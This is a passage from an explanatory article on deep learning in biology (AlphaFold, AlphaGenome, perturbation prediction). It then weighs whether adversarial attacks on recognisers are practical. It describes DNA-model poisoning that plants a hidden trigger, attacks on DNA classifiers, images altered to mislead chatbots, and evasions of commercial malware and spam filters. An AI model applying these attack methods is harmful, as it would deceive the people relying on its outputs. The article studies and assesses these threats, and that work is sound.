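AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. It keeps the table of pairs, relies less on the alignment, and builds the structure by *diffusion*. During training, the researchers take a known structure $x$, add random noise $n$ of strength $\sigma$ to the atoms' positions, and train a network $D$ to recover the original. In simplified form it minimises

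$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert D(x+\sigma n,\,\sigma,\,z)-x\big\rVert^2,$$

where $z$ is the information from the earlier layers. To predict a new structure, the program starts with a random cloud of atoms and removes the noise in many steps.

### Blind tests of protein structures

Structure prediction has an unusually good test of accuracy. In CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, researchers predict structures that laboratories are about to solve but have not yet made public. This prevents training on the answers, which is a real problem on the speech leaderboard. CASP takes place every two years, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results (CASP, 2026). In 2024, over 100 groups submitted more than 120,000 models for over 150 targets.

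A common score for a single protein is the global distance test,

$$\text{GDT}=\frac{P_1+P_2+P_4+P_8}{4},$$

where $P_d$ is the percentage of amino acids that lie within $d$ ångströms of their true position after the best overlay. An ångström is a tenth of a nanometre, and neighbouring atoms in a protein are typically one to two ångströms apart. If 70% of the amino acids are within 1 ångström, 85% within 2, 95% within 4 and all within 8, the score is 87.5.

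According to The Scientist, AlphaFold 2 reached an accuracy of almost 90%, compared with at most 60% for earlier systems. CASP reports that predictors got the overall fold of most proteins right for the first time in 2018, and that many predicted structures rivalled experimental ones in 2020. It also reports an enormous improvement in 2022 for complexes, in which several proteins fit together.

The abstract of *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* calls the folding of single protein domains (parts of a protein that fold on their own) "nearly solved", because no fold was missed in the 2024 round. Truncated sequences remained difficult, as did proteins that change shape when they bind to another chain. The organisers also saw signs of a plateau in progress, and they call immune complexes, such as an antibody attached to its target, a major area of failure. For RNA and DNA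 structures, deep networks were usually no better than older methods, and both failed badly when no similar structure was known.

The 2026 round concentrated on these weak areas. CASP told laboratories that, as a rule of thumb, a structure was probably too easy if AlphaFold 3 could model it well, so average scores could fall even if the methods improved. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's program, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction engines in parallel and selects among their candidate structures. The supercomputer centre itself supplied this information, and the article gives ranks but no scores, so it does not show whether the predictions for immune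 complexes are now good enough to use.

OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* claims that the company's latest general-purpose models match or beat specialised ones on most of the protein tasks tested, without calling any specialised model. It reports that they are clearly weak at predicting complete structures. The tests are OpenAI's own, so the results are not comparable to those of a blind assessment.

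### AlphaGenome and gene regulation

More than 98% of genetic differences between people lie outside the parts of DNA that specify proteins, according to *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026). These differences can change how much of a protein a cell makes or which pieces of the RNA the cell keeps, though they cannot directly change the protein's sequence. AlphaGenome, another Google DeepMind network, predicts these effects.

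Its input is a stretch of about one million letters. Convolutional layers, similar to those in image networks, detect short patterns and shorten the sequence in stages until each vector represents 128 letters. Transformer layers then mix the roughly 8,000 resulting vectors, so that a regulatory switch can influence the prediction for a gene hundreds of thousands of letters away. Further layers expand the sequence back to one vector per letter. Avsec and colleagues chose the input length because 99% of known pairs of a switch and its gene (465 of 471) fit within a million letters.

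The output consists of 5,930 *tracks* for human DNA. A track gives a number for each position, or each short interval, such as how much RNA a certain type of cell makes from it. To estimate the effect of a mutation, researchers run the network $F$ on the sequence with and without it and compare the tracks:

$$\text{predicted effect}=F(x_{\text{mutated}})-F(x_{\text{reference}}).$$

In one example, a person lacked four DNA letters in the gene *DLG1*, and AlphaGenome correctly predicted that cells in the artery wall would leave out an entire section of the gene's RNA.

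Avsec and colleagues trained the network in two stages. In the first, several copies learned to predict laboratory measurements. To test how well these predictions generalised, they trained some copies on three quarters of the genome and scored them on parts of the rest. In the second stage, one "student" network learned to reproduce the combined predictions of copies trained on the whole genome, including their predictions for artificially mutated DNA. The student takes less than a second to predict the effects of a mutation.

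AlphaGenome beat the best available competitor on 22 of 24 tests of track prediction, and matched or beat it on 25 of 26 tests of mutation effects. Some margins were small. AlphaGenome scored 0.66, on a scale where 1 is perfect, at finding disease-causing mutations that disrupt RNA processing and either lie deep inside non-coding sections or do not change the protein. An older network called Pangolin scored 0.64. In a laboratory test of such disruptions, Pangolin scored 0.54 and AlphaGenome 0.51.

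The gain was larger for mutations that change how active a gene is. When Avsec and colleagues set a threshold at which 90% of the predicted directions (up or down) were right, AlphaGenome covered 41% of the known mutations and its predecessor, Borzoi, 19%.

AlphaGenome predicts the direction of an effect much better than its size. Across 17,675 known effects, the rank correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.50, but it fell to 0.10 when the researchers ignored the signs and compared only sizes. The network also has trouble with differences between cell types and underestimates the effects of very distant switches. The developers ran these tests themselves, although they used public data and rival models.

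### Where simple sums do better

Deep networks are not the most accurate method for every task in biology. Drug researchers want to predict how switching one or two genes on or off affects a cell's other genes, because there are far too many combinations to test in the laboratory. Several groups have trained large networks on measurements from millions of single cells, partly for this purpose.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven deep networks with some deliberately simple formulas. Their first test used an experiment that had raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in a line of leukaemia cells. The networks trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, and then predicted the results for the remaining 62 pairs. The simplest serious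 competitor adds up the separate effects:

$$\hat y^{AB}=y^{A}+y^{B}-y^{\varnothing},$$

where $y^{A}$ and $y^{B}$ are the logarithms of gene activity after changing gene A or gene B alone, and $y^{\varnothing}$ is the value in untreated cells. If some gene has a value of 5 in untreated cells, 6 after changing A and 5.5 after changing B, the formula predicts 6.5 after changing both. It learns nothing from the pairs and cannot predict that two genes interact. All seven networks had substantially larger errors.

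Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also looked for interactions, where the effect of a pair of genes differs from the sum of their individual effects. The sum cannot predict interactions, so they compared the networks with a rule that always predicts the same activity as in untreated cells, and no network did better. In another test, on single genes missing from the training data, no network consistently beat the average response over the training set. The best predictor was a linear formula that used results from similar experiments in a different type of cell.

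For most genes, three of the networks predicted the same activity whichever genes the experimenters had altered, which may help explain their errors. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the networks' developers to check the code, which makes a simple coding mistake less likely. They note that they used only four datasets, all from cancer cells.

Other groups reached similar conclusions. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) of the drug company Pfizer found that a simple baseline beat the best deep networks. In *Systema*, simple averages performed about as well as three established networks on ten datasets. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* extends the comparison to four more datasets and to a related task in which a known treatment is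 applied to a new group of cells.

The main reply is that an overall score may hide a method's failure on the genes that matter. If altering one gene affects 20 others out of 1,000, a method that always predicts the average still gets the other 980 nearly right. *Diversity by Design* (2025) argues for better-calibrated measures and for training that stops networks from giving nearly the same answer every time. A review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, notes that newer comparisons include measures on which the large networks do better, and considers the matter undecided. The choice of measure probably does not explain everything, because Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues got the same result when they scored the pairs test on only the genes whose activity changed most.

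### What counts as a small change

The usual measure of a change to a sequence is the number of letters that differ. Unlike the norms used for images, this measure allows a tester to try every small change. A sequence of 300 letters has only 900 single-letter substitutions and 403,650 ways to replace two letters. A tester can therefore find the exact robust accuracy when one or two letters may change, whereas attacks on images give only an upper limit. There are already about 120 million ways to replace three letters, so testers have to rely on attacks for larger changes.

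The number of letters changed in a DNA sequence does not show whether the correct answer has changed. The codons GAA and GAG both specify glutamic acid, so swapping one for the other, called a *synonymous* substitution, leaves the protein unchanged. Changing GAG to GTG is also a single-letter edit, but it replaces glutamic acid with valine. At one position in a haemoglobin gene, this edit causes sickle-cell disease in people who inherit it from both parents.

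An altered sequence is an adversarial example only if its correct label has stayed the same. This is usually easy to check in a photograph by looking at it, but nobody can tell by looking at a DNA sequence.

Researchers can try to choose edits that leave the correct answer unchanged. For a task that depends only on the protein, they can restrict the attack to swapping synonymous codons, which encode the same amino acid. Since 61 codons specify 20 amino acids, about three each, a protein of 100 amino acids has roughly $3^{100}$ possible coding sequences, a number with 48 digits. Reading the opposite strand of the same DNA is also safe for many tasks, since the molecule is identical. Avsec and colleagues used opposite-strand sequences when they trained AlphaGenome.

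When the input is a protein, researchers often allow an amino acid to be replaced by a chemically similar one, such as leucine by isoleucine. A standard table, BLOSUM62, scores how readily the amino acids in each pair have replaced each other during evolution. These substitutions are usually harmless, but one in the wrong place can disable the protein.

Even a synonymous change is not always harmless, because the same letters can also affect which parts of the RNA the cell keeps. This is why the tests of AlphaGenome include disease-causing mutations that don't change the protein's sequence. DNA outside genes has no codons to preserve. A protein that regulates a gene may attach to a pattern of only 6 to 20 letters, so replacing a few of them can prevent it from attaching, and a network that then predicts "no binding" is correct.

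### GenoArmory's attacks on five DNA models

This problem matters when interpreting the largest comparison of attacks on DNA networks. *GenoArmory* (Luo, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tested five networks that were first trained on large collections of DNA and then on specific tasks, using 26 datasets with sequences of 70 to 1,000 letters. The tasks are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sequence contains a *promoter*, the region where copying of a gene starts, or whether a certain regulatory protein binds to it.

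Two of the four attacks, BertAttack and TextFooler, come from research on written language. They find the words that most affect a classifier's output and replace them with alternatives that should fit. On DNA, they treat short runs of letters as words. The third attack is projected gradient descent. The fourth, FIMBA, was designed for genetic data and changes the features that contribute most to a prediction.

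Luo and colleagues define the attack success rate as the relative loss of accuracy,

$$\frac{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{attacked}}}{A_{\text{clean}}}.$$

If an attack lowers accuracy from 80% to 40%, the rate is 50%.

| Attack | DNABERT-2 | Nucleotide Transformer | Nucleotide Transformer 2 | GenomeOcean | HyenaDNA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BertAttack | 96.2% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.0% |
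| TextFooler | 92.4% | 96.7% | 96.6% | 99.5% | 88.5% | 94.7% |
| Projected gradient descent | 38.3% | 38.2% | 34.4% | 36.6% | 47.9% | 39.1% |
| FIMBA | 39.9% | 37.7% | 36.5% | 41.1% | 30.4% | 37.1% |

The two groups of rates mean different things. On a yes-or-no question with equally common answers, guessing is right half the time. A network with 80% accuracy that loses 39% of that accuracy is left with about 49%, so it may be guessing. If it loses 99%, it is right less than 1% of the time, which means the attack reversed nearly every correct answer.

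The results also vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Projected gradient descent had no effect on HyenaDNA for one mouse dataset but reduced its accuracy by 97% for one human dataset.

Luo and colleagues limit how much the altered sequence may differ from the original, but their definition of an attack does not require the correct label to stay the same. The language attacks depend on synonyms, such as "movie" for "film", that leave a review's meaning intact, but the letters of a promoter have no list of synonyms. They also report that the attacks often changed biologically important regions, and take this as a sign that the networks have learned meaningful features. The same finding is equally a reason to suspect that some of the edits destroyed the promoter or the binding site, in which case the network's new answer was correct.

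The 99% is therefore an upper limit on the share of accuracy lost to real mistakes under this attack. The true figure could still be high, because the attacks had to reverse the answer for sequences without a promoter too, and a few random-looking edits seldom create one. Convincing evidence would require testing the altered sequences in the laboratory, or at least restricting the edits to positions known not to matter.

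The three defences came from research on language and images, and their benefits did not carry over well from one attack to another. Under TextFooler, HyenaDNA kept about 12% of its accuracy without a defence and 84% after training on TextFooler's examples. Under BertAttack, the same training raised the share it kept only from 0.25% to 0.81%. With ADFAR, the strongest defence against BertAttack, DNABERT-2 kept 22% of its accuracy and the other four networks kept 7% or less.

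### Structure predictors and altered proteins

Researchers have found errors in both directions in structure predictors. In *Protein Folding Neural Networks Are Not Robust* (2021), Sumit Kumar Jha and colleagues searched for small sequence changes that greatly alter the structure predicted by RoseTTAFold, a network similar to AlphaFold 2. They used BLOSUM62 to limit the changes. Depending on the protein, the predicted structure shifted by between 0.1 and 34 ångströms, and the larger shifts produced a completely different shape. Related proteins usually keep their shape after such mild substitutions, so most of the large shifts are probably errors. But the study compares one prediction with another, so it cannot prove which is wrong in any particular case.

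The opposite error is a prediction that stays the same when the real structure changes. In 2022 Gwen Buel and Kylie Walters found that AlphaFold 2 predicted almost normal structures for mutant proteins that experiments had shown to be disrupted. This is probably because a mutation changes one row of the alignment, while the other rows, often thousands, still describe the healthy protein.

Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested a more extreme case in 2025, in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions*. A *ligand* is a molecule that attaches to a protein, as many drugs do. The researchers took a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, and replaced the amino acids that hold the ATP in place. One version used glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of the contacts with ATP,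 and another used phenylalanine, a bulky amino acid that fills the space where ATP sits. AlphaFold 3 and three similar networks still tended to put ATP in its original position, sometimes so close to the protein that atoms overlapped.

Here the correct answer changes, but the usual measure of robustness would count the unchanged prediction as a success. A network could get a perfect score for robust accuracy by ignoring the edited positions, and it would be useless for judging mutations. The results suggest that the networks rely heavily on training examples of similar proteins with ATP in the same place. This fits CASP's 2024 findings that predictions for drug-like molecules often fell short of experimental accuracy, especially when there was little data on related proteins.

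### Who could choose the sequence

These experiments assume that someone can edit the input, which is often unrealistic in biology. A patient cannot rewrite a few chosen letters of their genome before a test. An intruder who can alter a laboratory's files could usually alter the final report too, which is simpler. Keeping weights secret would not help much, because many DNA networks are public. AlphaFold 3 is an exception. Google DeepMind at first withheld its weights and, according to Understanding AI, now provides them at its discretion for certain non-commercial uses. OpenFold, an academic project with funding from drug companies, publishes competing models and their training data.

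Outsiders have more influence over the training data. Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Poisoning the Genome*, point out that DNA networks train on public databases that accept submissions from many contributors, and that a person cannot spot a suspicious DNA sequence by reading it, as they might with text. They added altered sequences to the training data of two networks. When these made up less than 1% of the data, the networks produced nonsense after a chosen short pattern but otherwise behaved normally, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem. Because the attack targets training, the input at the time of use can be genuine.

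The largest DNA collections contain trillions of letters, so an attacker would need to add billions unnoticed to make up one per cent. Koilakos and colleagues used fairly small networks, however, and cite research on language models in which 250 documents were enough regardless of the size of the collection. Whether this also holds for DNA is unknown. The smaller, labelled datasets used to adapt a network to a medical task look like an easier target. Koilakos and colleagues also corrupted some of the labels for mutations in *BRCA1*, a gene linked to breast cancer. On the affected part of the gene, a standard score for telling harmful mutations from harmless ones fell from 0.849 to 0.415, where guessing gives 0.5.

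A customer ordering synthetic DNA is the clearest case of a person who controls every letter of a sequence. Companies that make the DNA use software to check whether an order resembles a dangerous gene. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that several of these programs had missed some sequences of concern, and that updates to most of the programs had since substantially improved detection.

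## When a misled recogniser becomes a security problem

Misleading a network in a laboratory shows that a mistake is possible. The mistake becomes a security problem only if five conditions all hold. Someone must gain from the error. That person must control what the recogniser receives, and must have access to the model or to one similar enough for the attack to transfer. They must have no easier way to achieve the same result. Finally, the output must trigger an action without being checked by a person or by another part of the product, such as a car's memory of signs.

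A simple sum connects the gain with the cheaper routes. Suppose an attacker spends $F$ on preparation and then makes $n$ attempts. Each attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, and each success is worth $G$. The average profit is

$$V=n(pG-c)-F.$$

A rational attacker picks the method with the highest $V$, or does nothing if every $V$ is negative. In an invented example, a spammer rewords messages by hand, with no preparation. Each attempt costs €1 and has a 2% chance of bringing in €100, so 100 attempts make an average profit of €100. A computed attack might succeed 10% of the time but cost €5,000 to develop, on top of the same €1 per attempt. It would lose €4,100 over 100 attempts but make €85,000 over 10,000, compared with €10,000 for rewording. This suggests that computed attacks are worthwhile for people who can reuse them many times or who gain a great deal from one success.

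### Five systems compared

| System | Who gains from an error | Controls the input? | Can reach the model? | Cheaper route | Unchecked action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign reader in a car | Vandals, saboteurs | Yes, on a public road | Can rent the same car, but not see its weights | Cover or remove the sign | Rarely, while a driver is watching |
| Voice assistant | Thieves, pranksters | Yes, if the sound reaches the room | Can buy the same device | Say the command, or play a recording | Sometimes, for purchases or locks |
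| Face login | Account thieves | Yes, with their own face | Few attempts at the real login | Stolen password, faked video | Yes, the account opens |
| Image-checking chatbot | Propagandists, dishonest sellers | Yes, they post the picture | Anyone can query it, and similar encoders are public | A false caption, but without the chatbot's backing | Often, if readers believe the answer |
| Genetic test | Hardly anyone | No, a laboratory reads the sample | Many models are public, but the laboratory's system is not | Swap the sample or alter the report | Seldom, since a specialist usually reviews the result |

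The car and the voice assistant seem to be weaker targets than their prominence in the research literature suggests. Few people profit when a car misses a stop sign, and published attacks rarely worked on commercial cars. Hidden voice commands were unreliable when played through a loudspeaker, even if the attacker had the recogniser's weights. Face login meets most of the conditions for a security problem, but thieves have easier ways to get in. The genetic test meets almost none of them, unlike software that screens orders for synthetic DNA.

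The chatbot comes closest to meeting all five. This matters for the dispute below because the sceptics wrote before such chatbots were widely used.

### The sceptics' case

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked which real attackers, if any, need to keep their changes small. The group included Ian Goodfellow, who had introduced the fast gradient sign method. They found that well over fifty papers on defences used much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random test image and may change it only within a small limit. They then sorted attackers by what an altered input has to preserve, and looked for a realistic example of each kind.

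| What the attacker needs | Realistic example |
|---|---|
| The input looks identical to a given original | None found |
| The content survives, but the change may show | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| The input seems innocent | A disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards |
| The input delivers a payload | Spam, malicious software |
| Nothing in particular | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

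The boxing match shows why attackers often don't need to make their changes invisible. People who watch a pirated stream want the pirate to succeed, so they will put up with odd cropping or a large border. A hidden command to a voice assistant seems to need more subtlety, but only if someone is in the room to notice it and the device acts without answering aloud. If the device confirms a purchase aloud, that person finds out anyway.

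Gilmer and colleagues also examined the standard examples from papers on defences. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Designers of self-driving cars have to plan for missing signs anyway, because wind blows signs over. An impostor at a guarded door would prefer a good prosthetic disguise to patterned glasses, since the disguise also fools the guard. Malware writers can rewrite or encrypt their programs as they like, provided the programs still run.

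They accept that subtlety can help an attacker, for instance by providing deniability or more time before anyone notices. But they argue that an attacker who fails with an invisible change can switch to a visible one, or start from a different picture. A network could therefore score well on robust accuracy and still be easy for such an attacker to fool.

This argument is about what researchers should measure, and it gives no reason to think that deployed recognisers are safe. An attacker who is not limited to small changes can still make them, and has other options too. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) similarly says it is unclear how the usual threat model applies to deployed systems, and notes that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples.

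### What phishers do instead

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) looked at what criminals do. The paper grew out of a research seminar in July 2022, where participants from industry repeatedly said that "real attackers guess". The researchers, from universities and companies including Meta and Norton, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient calculations.

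They then obtained data from a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate well-known websites to steal passwords. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes how such a detector works. Deep networks measure how closely a page resembles the genuine sites of known brands. The detector treats a page as phishing if it is not one of those sites but the networks give a high confidence score that it imitates one. It lets pages with low scores through and sends those in between to a human analyst.

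The detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied gave uncertain scores to about 9,000 phishing pages in July 2022. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks that phishers have used for decades. The website of *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has screenshots of 100 evasive pages.

However, the sample contains only pages that left the detector unsure. A well-computed attack would so reduce the detector's confidence that a page is harmful that the page would pass as harmless and no analyst would see it. The 9,000 pages are therefore good evidence that old tricks still cause trouble for a modern detector, but weaker evidence that nobody uses new ones.

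A page that gets past the detector still has to fool a person. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people real phishing pages that had slipped past such a detector, without telling them that the study was about phishing. Most of the pages the company supplied were poorly made, and participants easily recognised some of the ones they were shown. Others deceived almost everyone, including people who worked in IT. People therefore stop some attacks, but they do not reliably stop the best ones.

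Query attacks that work well in experiments are also hard to run against real products. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam filter, which has four layers. The upper layers block mass attempts, often without deep learning, and few events reach the deep networks at the bottom. The filter does not return its result immediately, so a spammer may not know which message caused a block or whether a deep network was involved.

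Query counts also leave out much of the work an attack takes. In a 2021 competition to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing pages, not on an algorithm. Apruzzese and colleagues looked at 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. They found only three that gave any cost in money, and none of those counted people's time.

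An attacker can do harm without computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random edits to a file and keeps the best one, without computing which edits look promising. Square Attack works similarly and succeeds on nearly every photograph. The claim in the title of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper, that real attackers don't compute gradients, may therefore be true even where the networks are easy to beat.

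For some systems, doubts persist about whether these attacks are practical. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) calls gradient attacks impractical against software that looks for intruders in network traffic, because outsiders cannot see or query the model and because the measurements it uses depend on one another. An attacker who alters one measurement may have to alter several others to keep the traffic valid.

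### Why new deployments may change the answer

Zhang and colleagues, who misled commercial chatbots with altered pictures, accept that simpler methods have often been enough in practice. But they argue that hiding the change is useful with chatbots, because a person who asks a chatbot about a picture assumes that it sees what they see. An obvious alteration would give the person a reason to doubt the answer.

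In their account, the model's response to an attack must serve the attacker's purpose, and some observer must accept what they see. The observer depends on the fraud. With false news it is the reader. With a rigged product picture it may be an auditor who inspects the listing months later, so the seller needs a picture that looks like a routine upload. Someone who smuggles forbidden images past a filter instead needs other users to recognise the content while the model does not.

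They also distinguish two kinds of trust that an attacker can exploit. People may believe a model's output, and a platform may treat a picture as acceptable because the model processed it. An ordinary false caption can also mislead readers, but it benefits from neither kind of trust, so the easier route is less attractive here than it is for a stop sign.

It is less clear that Zhang and colleagues have filled the empty row in the sceptics' table. Their attacker usually chooses the starting picture, and most readers never see the original, so the altered picture only has to look ordinary. The attack therefore belongs under inputs that seem innocent, a category in which the sceptics already had examples. Such attacks now take less effort, however. An attacker can make a suitable picture with a method from 2017 and some free encoders, then post it as often as they like, so in the earlier sum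 $F$ is small and $n$ can be large.

The reply makes a convincing case that attackers have the opportunity, but gives much less evidence that they use it. The attacks were the researchers' own demonstrations, which cannot show how many propagandists or sellers have tried the same thing.

### Medical images and billing fraud

*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson et al., *Science*, 2019) begins with why someone would want to mislead a medical classifier. American doctors often earn more when they perform more procedures, and insurers use software to help decide which claims to pay. Suppose an insurer pays for the removal of a mole only if an image classifier finds signs of cancer. A dishonest doctor could slightly alter the photograph of a harmless mole so that the classifier finds those signs, and then collect the fee.

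In a preprint the year before, the group had shown that such attacks work on three kinds of medical classifier, which looked for diabetic damage in photographs of the retina, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and melanoma in pictures of skin.

This case meets the conditions better than most. The doctor benefits directly, both takes and submits the picture, and can do this for many patients. If the insurer has automated the payment, perhaps no person looks at the picture.

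A dishonest doctor can already enter a false billing code, which takes no computing, and insurers would introduce an image check partly to stop that. The doctor could then send a picture of someone else's tumour, but an auditor might notice that it shows the wrong patient. Altering the patient's own picture avoids this problem. Finlayson and colleagues described a possible fraud, not a recorded one. The risk depends on how far insurers let a classifier decide without review.

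### Malware, spam and the catalogues of attacks

Among commercial recognisers, security filters have the longest record of attacks. In July 2019 the Australian firm Skylight Cyber announced a way to bypass Cylance's antivirus product, which used machine learning to score programs. Skylight's researchers copied strings of text from a popular video game and added them to the end of malicious files. The added text did nothing when the programs ran, but it caused the product to pass most of the 384 malicious files they tried as harmless.

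The same year, Will Pearce and Nick Landers showed how to get past Proofpoint's email filter, which wrote its scores into the hidden headers of the emails it processed. They collected these scores, trained a copy of the filter on them, and used the copy to find words that improved an email's score. This was a transfer attack on a commercial product, using a surrogate model. Neither case describes the products as they are now. Both came from security researchers who published their findings, so they show that the attacks were practical but not that criminals used them.

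Both appear in ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems run by MITRE, an American non-profit organisation. ATLAS also describes a real crime in China, where two people got past the face check of a local tax system, starting in 2018, and issued false invoices that brought in about $77 million. They bought photographs of faces, turned them into videos and fed the videos to the system through a phone with a hijacked camera, without needing to compute a perturbation.

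Not every catalogue entry records a crime. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed ATLAS cases and well-known papers presented as practical. In some, academics had attacked a production system without malice, and it was unclear who would want to attack it maliciously. In others, a real attacker would not have achieved their aim. In *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, Tidjon and Khomh (2022) analysed 89 attack scenarios that they call real-world, but they drew these from the research literature as well as from ATLAS and the AI Incident Database, so the total is weak evidence of how often attacks happen.

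### What practitioners report

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed staff at 28 organisations, most of them in security-sensitive fields. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 did nothing to secure their machine learning systems. Ten organisations said poisoned training data would hurt them most, two chose adversarial examples and none chose physical adversarial examples. The researchers note that none of these organisations seemed to make anything like cars or drones. One security analyst worried mainly about targeted phishing emails and said that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

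Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, but only five of their descriptions concerned attacks on machine learning itself, and three of those involved misleading inputs. Two were about driving systems that misread images, and the practitioners who reported them doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. The third was about job applicants who adjusted their applications to suit the software.

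That leaves one fairly clear case in 139, and it probably involved guesswork. Another participant mentioned users who tested different comments against an abuse filter and told one another what got through. Nine replies were too vague to classify, so the true count could be somewhat higher.

The practitioners who considered such attacks irrelevant mostly said that outsiders could not access the data or that the attack did not fit their product. Seven doubted that anyone would be motivated enough to attack. These reasons are three of the five conditions, and the practitioners arrived at them by themselves.

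*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) tested the condition about access in a larger survey of 271 practitioners, conducted between April and July 2023. Outsiders had the access needed for a white-box attack in 4.1% of cases and for a black-box attack in 34.6%. Most experiments that give the attacker the weights therefore assume unusual access, while the query access assumed in other experiments is fairly common.

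Some attacks also depend on how many queries a system allows. About 36% of the practitioners allowed outsiders no queries, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and about 16% set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range that eight of the eleven query attacks in the comparison needed. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research concentrates on a middle range that companies seldom allow. Even a limit just below 100 may not protect an image classifier that reveals its scores, because Square Attack often needs so few queries.

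In the survey, 48.1% of practitioners said they took someone else's model and trained it further. The attacks on private copies of public speech models worked in this situation, so the survey's figure for white-box access probably understates what an outsider can do.

Newer surveys add little evidence on how common attacks are. For *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023. Those with a background in security were more concerned about such attacks than the others, but 12 responses are too few for an industry-wide estimate. The better figures are three to six years old and predate most of the chatbots and shopping agents that now act on pictures.

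### Cloned voices and swapped faces

Documented frauds using synthetic voices and faces are much easier to find. In 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the head of a British energy company had transferred €220,000 after a call from someone who sounded like his boss at the German parent company. In 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup sent fraudsters about HK$200 million (US$25 million) after a video call with people who appeared to be senior colleagues.

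These frauds resemble adversarial examples in that somebody uses a computer to prepare a misleading input. But the frauds misled people, and no recogniser made a mistake in either one. Speech recognition software would have transcribed the fake boss's words correctly.

Cloned voices can also fool machines. In 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox used a synthetic copy of his own voice to pass his bank's telephone identity check. This differs from an adversarial attack, because an adversarial example misleads the network but not a person, while a good clone misleads both. The voice check correctly finds that the clone resembles the victim's voice but fails to detect that it is synthetic. Even a recogniser with perfect robust accuracy would accept the clone, because the clone is not made by slightly altering a recording that the recogniser should reject.

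Losses from voice cloning therefore do not measure the damage done by adversarial perturbations, but they show that the other conditions hold in these settings, since the fraudsters gained a great deal and nobody checked the payment in time. Cloning also helps explain why documented attacks on speech recognisers are so rare. A thief with a short recording of someone's voice can use a ready-made cloning service, which is far easier than computing a hidden command.

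### What missing cases can show

Apruzzese and colleagues caution that, despite their negative result, some attackers may be using gradients undetected. They call proving that no attacker does so a *probatio diabolica*, a legal term for something almost impossible to prove. A successful adversarial picture looks normal to people and misleads the system that could have detected it. If a shopper buys the wrong watch on a chatbot's advice, people will probably assume the chatbot made a mistake, and nobody will inspect the pixels.

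A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let $q$ be the share of organisations that have suffered a computed attack and $d$ the chance that a victim notices. Suppose that none of 139 organisations reports one. At the usual 95% level of confidence, the data rule out only values of $q$ for which

$$(1-qd)^{139}<0.05, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q>\frac{0.021}{d}.$$

At most about 2% of organisations have suffered such an attack if victims always notice, but the limit rises to 21% if they notice only one time in ten. Nobody knows $d$, the chance that a victim notices, and the survey respondents were not a random sample.

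The lack of cases is more informative for spam and phishing, where there are many attackers, attacks pay well, and analysts study the pages and messages that cause trouble. If attackers commonly used computed perturbations, some would probably have turned up among the thousands of odd pages that detectors flag. Simple tricks probably still dominate, or at least did in 2022.

The same lack of reported incidents is very weak evidence about chatbots that check pictures, because the search of the AI Incident Database took place before people routinely asked Grok whether a photograph was real. Later papers, such as *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* in 2026, repeat the search's result without searching again.

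Past records also reflect the alternatives attackers had at the time. If a bank starts using a network to detect synthetic voices, a fraudster whose cloned voice no longer gets through has a reason to add a computed change to it. If an insurer checks images to stop false billing codes, a dishonest doctor has a similar reason to alter the images.

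## Defences and legal duties

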